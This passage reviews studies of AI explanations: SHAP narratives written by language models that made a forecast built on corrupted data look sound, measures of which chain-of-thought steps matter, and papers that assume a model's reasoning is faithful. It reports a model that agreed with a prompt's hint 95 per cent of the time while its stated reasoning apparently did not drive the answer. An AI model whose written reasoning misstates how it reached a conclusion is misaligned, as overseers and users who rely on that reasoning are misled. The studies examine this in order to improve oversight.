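Someone may want an explanation to help them predict a model's behavior or decide whether to trust a particular output. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the second use with narratives written from SHAP values. A statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity consumption, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values into short explanations. In an earlier study, the two language models' narratives had received average quality ratings of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5.

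The same two language models then acted as readers, standing in for non-experts. They completed five experiments based on 60 weeks of forecasts. In most cases, they saw the SHAP values and forecast data both with and without the narrative, so the comparison isolates what the narrative adds.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
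| The same task, in an experiment with placebo narratives | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the fourth row, for instance, the data are compatible with anything from somewhat lower odds of a correct answer to more than four times the odds.

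Readers given the placebo, a narrative about a different week, were right 45.8 per cent of the time. Their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.90, compared with 3.95 with the real narrative and 3.81 with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. This is probably too strong, because the placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance, and the real narrative did not reliably raise confidence in the experiment in the first row either.

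The last row is more worrying, because readers already accepted 70 per cent of the forecasts made from corrupted data as reliable without the narrative, and 85 per cent with it. The researchers had made the record of recent consumption too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The model produced forecasts from these figures, SHAP scored the inputs, and the language models wrote narratives that matched the scores. Readers also accepted more of the good forecasts with the narrative, so it seems to have made them more trusting in general.

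A narrative can therefore be faithful to the model and still make a bad forecast look sound. In this case, the narrative correctly identified the inputs that produced the forecast but included no warning that they made no sense for the season. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the narrative.

Many people would find a table of SHAP values hard to read, so prose could help them more than it helped a language model with the same numbers. People might also be more easily impressed by fluent writing. The study covers one household and one kind of corruption, and both readers were older language models.

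### Identifying the steps that mattered

Readers of a long chain of thought have the different problem of working out which steps influenced the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants to identify which steps in a reasoning text causally influenced later ones. The researchers had determined the correct choices by counterfactual measurements.

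The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Pooling their judgments helped only a little. When they largely agreed on a question, the majority was right 42 per cent of the time. This suggests that people can read all of the reasoning and still have almost no idea how its parts depend on one another.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether language models can do better at a related task. They measure a step's importance by its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

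advantage = p(final answer | steps up to and including this one) − p(final answer | steps before it)

To estimate the two probabilities, they stopped the chain at each point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step counts as consequential if it almost certainly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

Two steps in a model's solution to a geometry problem show why the text can be a poor guide to how much a step affects the answer. In one, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem. In the other, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both read like the same self-check, but the first did not change the probability of the final answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

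The main experiment used mathematics problems and reasoning chains by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, in which only 1.8 per cent of steps were consequential. Language models without special training for the task did better than chance at finding these steps, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But even the best scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

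Du and colleagues then trained four models as critics on measured examples. The table shows how many of the steps these critics ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were consequential. The last column estimates how well a perfect critic would score, given the noise.

| Chain's final answer | Trained critics | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The critics' success with wrong answers may be less impressive than it looks. When a model gets a problem wrong, its answer is often not fixed until it writes it down, so a critic can score well by pointing to the last step. With right answers, the steps that matter are more likely to be those where the model found a way to solve the problem. Users would most like to find those steps, but the text gave little indication of where they were.

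Advantage can also show whether the reasoning still affects the answer when a prompt contains a hint, which a search for acknowledgments cannot. Du and colleagues gave a reasoning version of Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the model's chains contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15 per cent, and the model agreed with the hint 95 per cent of the time. In most of the hinted chains, the answer was apparently settled before the reasoning began. A chain that mentions the hint may therefore still consist of steps that made no difference to the answer.

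A step with no advantage can still be necessary. If a model reliably writes a necessary step whenever it reaches that point, the probability of the final answer is already high before the step, so the step cannot raise it. The transformers that He and colleagues trained to track rotations needed their chains to do the task, but they were always right with them, so each step would have had an advantage of about zero. Other tests have to show whether the model needed a step, because advantage measures only whether the step changed the expected outcome.

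### Inferring more than an explanation supports

People can also misread an explanation that is accurate. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They showed them an applicant's score for a higher credit limit, with three charts to explain it:

- SHAP values for the applicant's features.
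- A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score.
- Curves that show how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

Participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant should change. No single chart contained enough information to answer all four questions, but participants rarely said so. They usually read the displayed information correctly, then relied on assumptions about how the chart worked to supply what was missing.

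Four participants used SHAP values to decide whether a feature's value should go up or down. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant needed to increase them. Seven thought the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important for the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape or size of its curve and assumed that the same curves would apply to other applicants.

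The mistake about SHAP values matters for the lending narratives too. An applicant who reads that a 48-month loan counted against the application will naturally infer how much a shorter loan would help, but SHAP values cannot determine this, as the example of the two hypothetical lenders showed.

Showing participants all three charts together did not reliably correct their mistakes, even though the charts now contained the answers to all four questions. Participants tended to stick with the chart they found easiest and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question did not solve the problem either. One participant saw the SHAP values but still preferred to read importance from the curves, because the curves also showed what would happen after a change.

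Xuan and colleagues compare these charts to "leaky" abstractions in software, which hide details that people need to use them correctly. They propose a chatbot that first checks whether the current explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why not, then provides an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported inferences from both SHAP values and curves.

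The nine interviews can show how such misunderstandings arise but not how common they are. They were also about charts, not prose. A written narrative could include a sentence about its limits, for example that the scores do not show what effect a shorter loan would have. The interviews suggest that readers will not recognize such limits on their own.

### Chains of thought in research systems

Readers can safely infer little from a chain of thought, so it matters how often people rely on one. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers posted between April 2024 and June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought. They used GPT-4o to assign each paper, based on excerpts, to one of five levels according to what the paper claimed the chain could explain.

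In 15.2 per cent of the papers, the authors presented the chain to readers as an explanation but did not otherwise rely on it. In another 18.6 per cent, part of the method, such as diagnosing errors by reading the chain, depended on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. In a further 3.1 per cent, the authors relied on the chain for safety or to claim that the system was fit to use. The last two groups make up the 21.7 per cent of papers whose central claims would fail if the chains were unfaithful. This share did not fall over the period, although evidence of unfaithful chains accumulated.

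The share of papers making such claims was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm: 14 of 35 papers on medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous vehicles and robots, and 3 of 13 on law and finance. In a typical medical system, a model reads a chest scan, estimates the likelihood of lung cancer and writes out the steps that supposedly led to its estimate. The samples are small, especially for law and finance, but a doctor is more likely to act on such an explanation than someone reading a benchmark result is.

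The overall figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and found no such claim, or only a passing one, in ten papers that GPT-4o had put in the top two levels. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so the researcher disagreed with nearly half of those labels. Most of the ten used the chain in their method, for instance to reward a model during training, without claiming that it explained anything. Barez and colleagues do not report how many papers GPT-4o missed, and those could partly offset the error.

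The survey covers research papers, so it does not show how companies or their customers use chains of thought. Using an unfaithful chain is also not always a mistake. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation can help a doctor check the diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, because the textbook reasons are sound whether or not the model used them. It will not help the doctor predict which patients the model will misdiagnose, because those errors will come from the copying.
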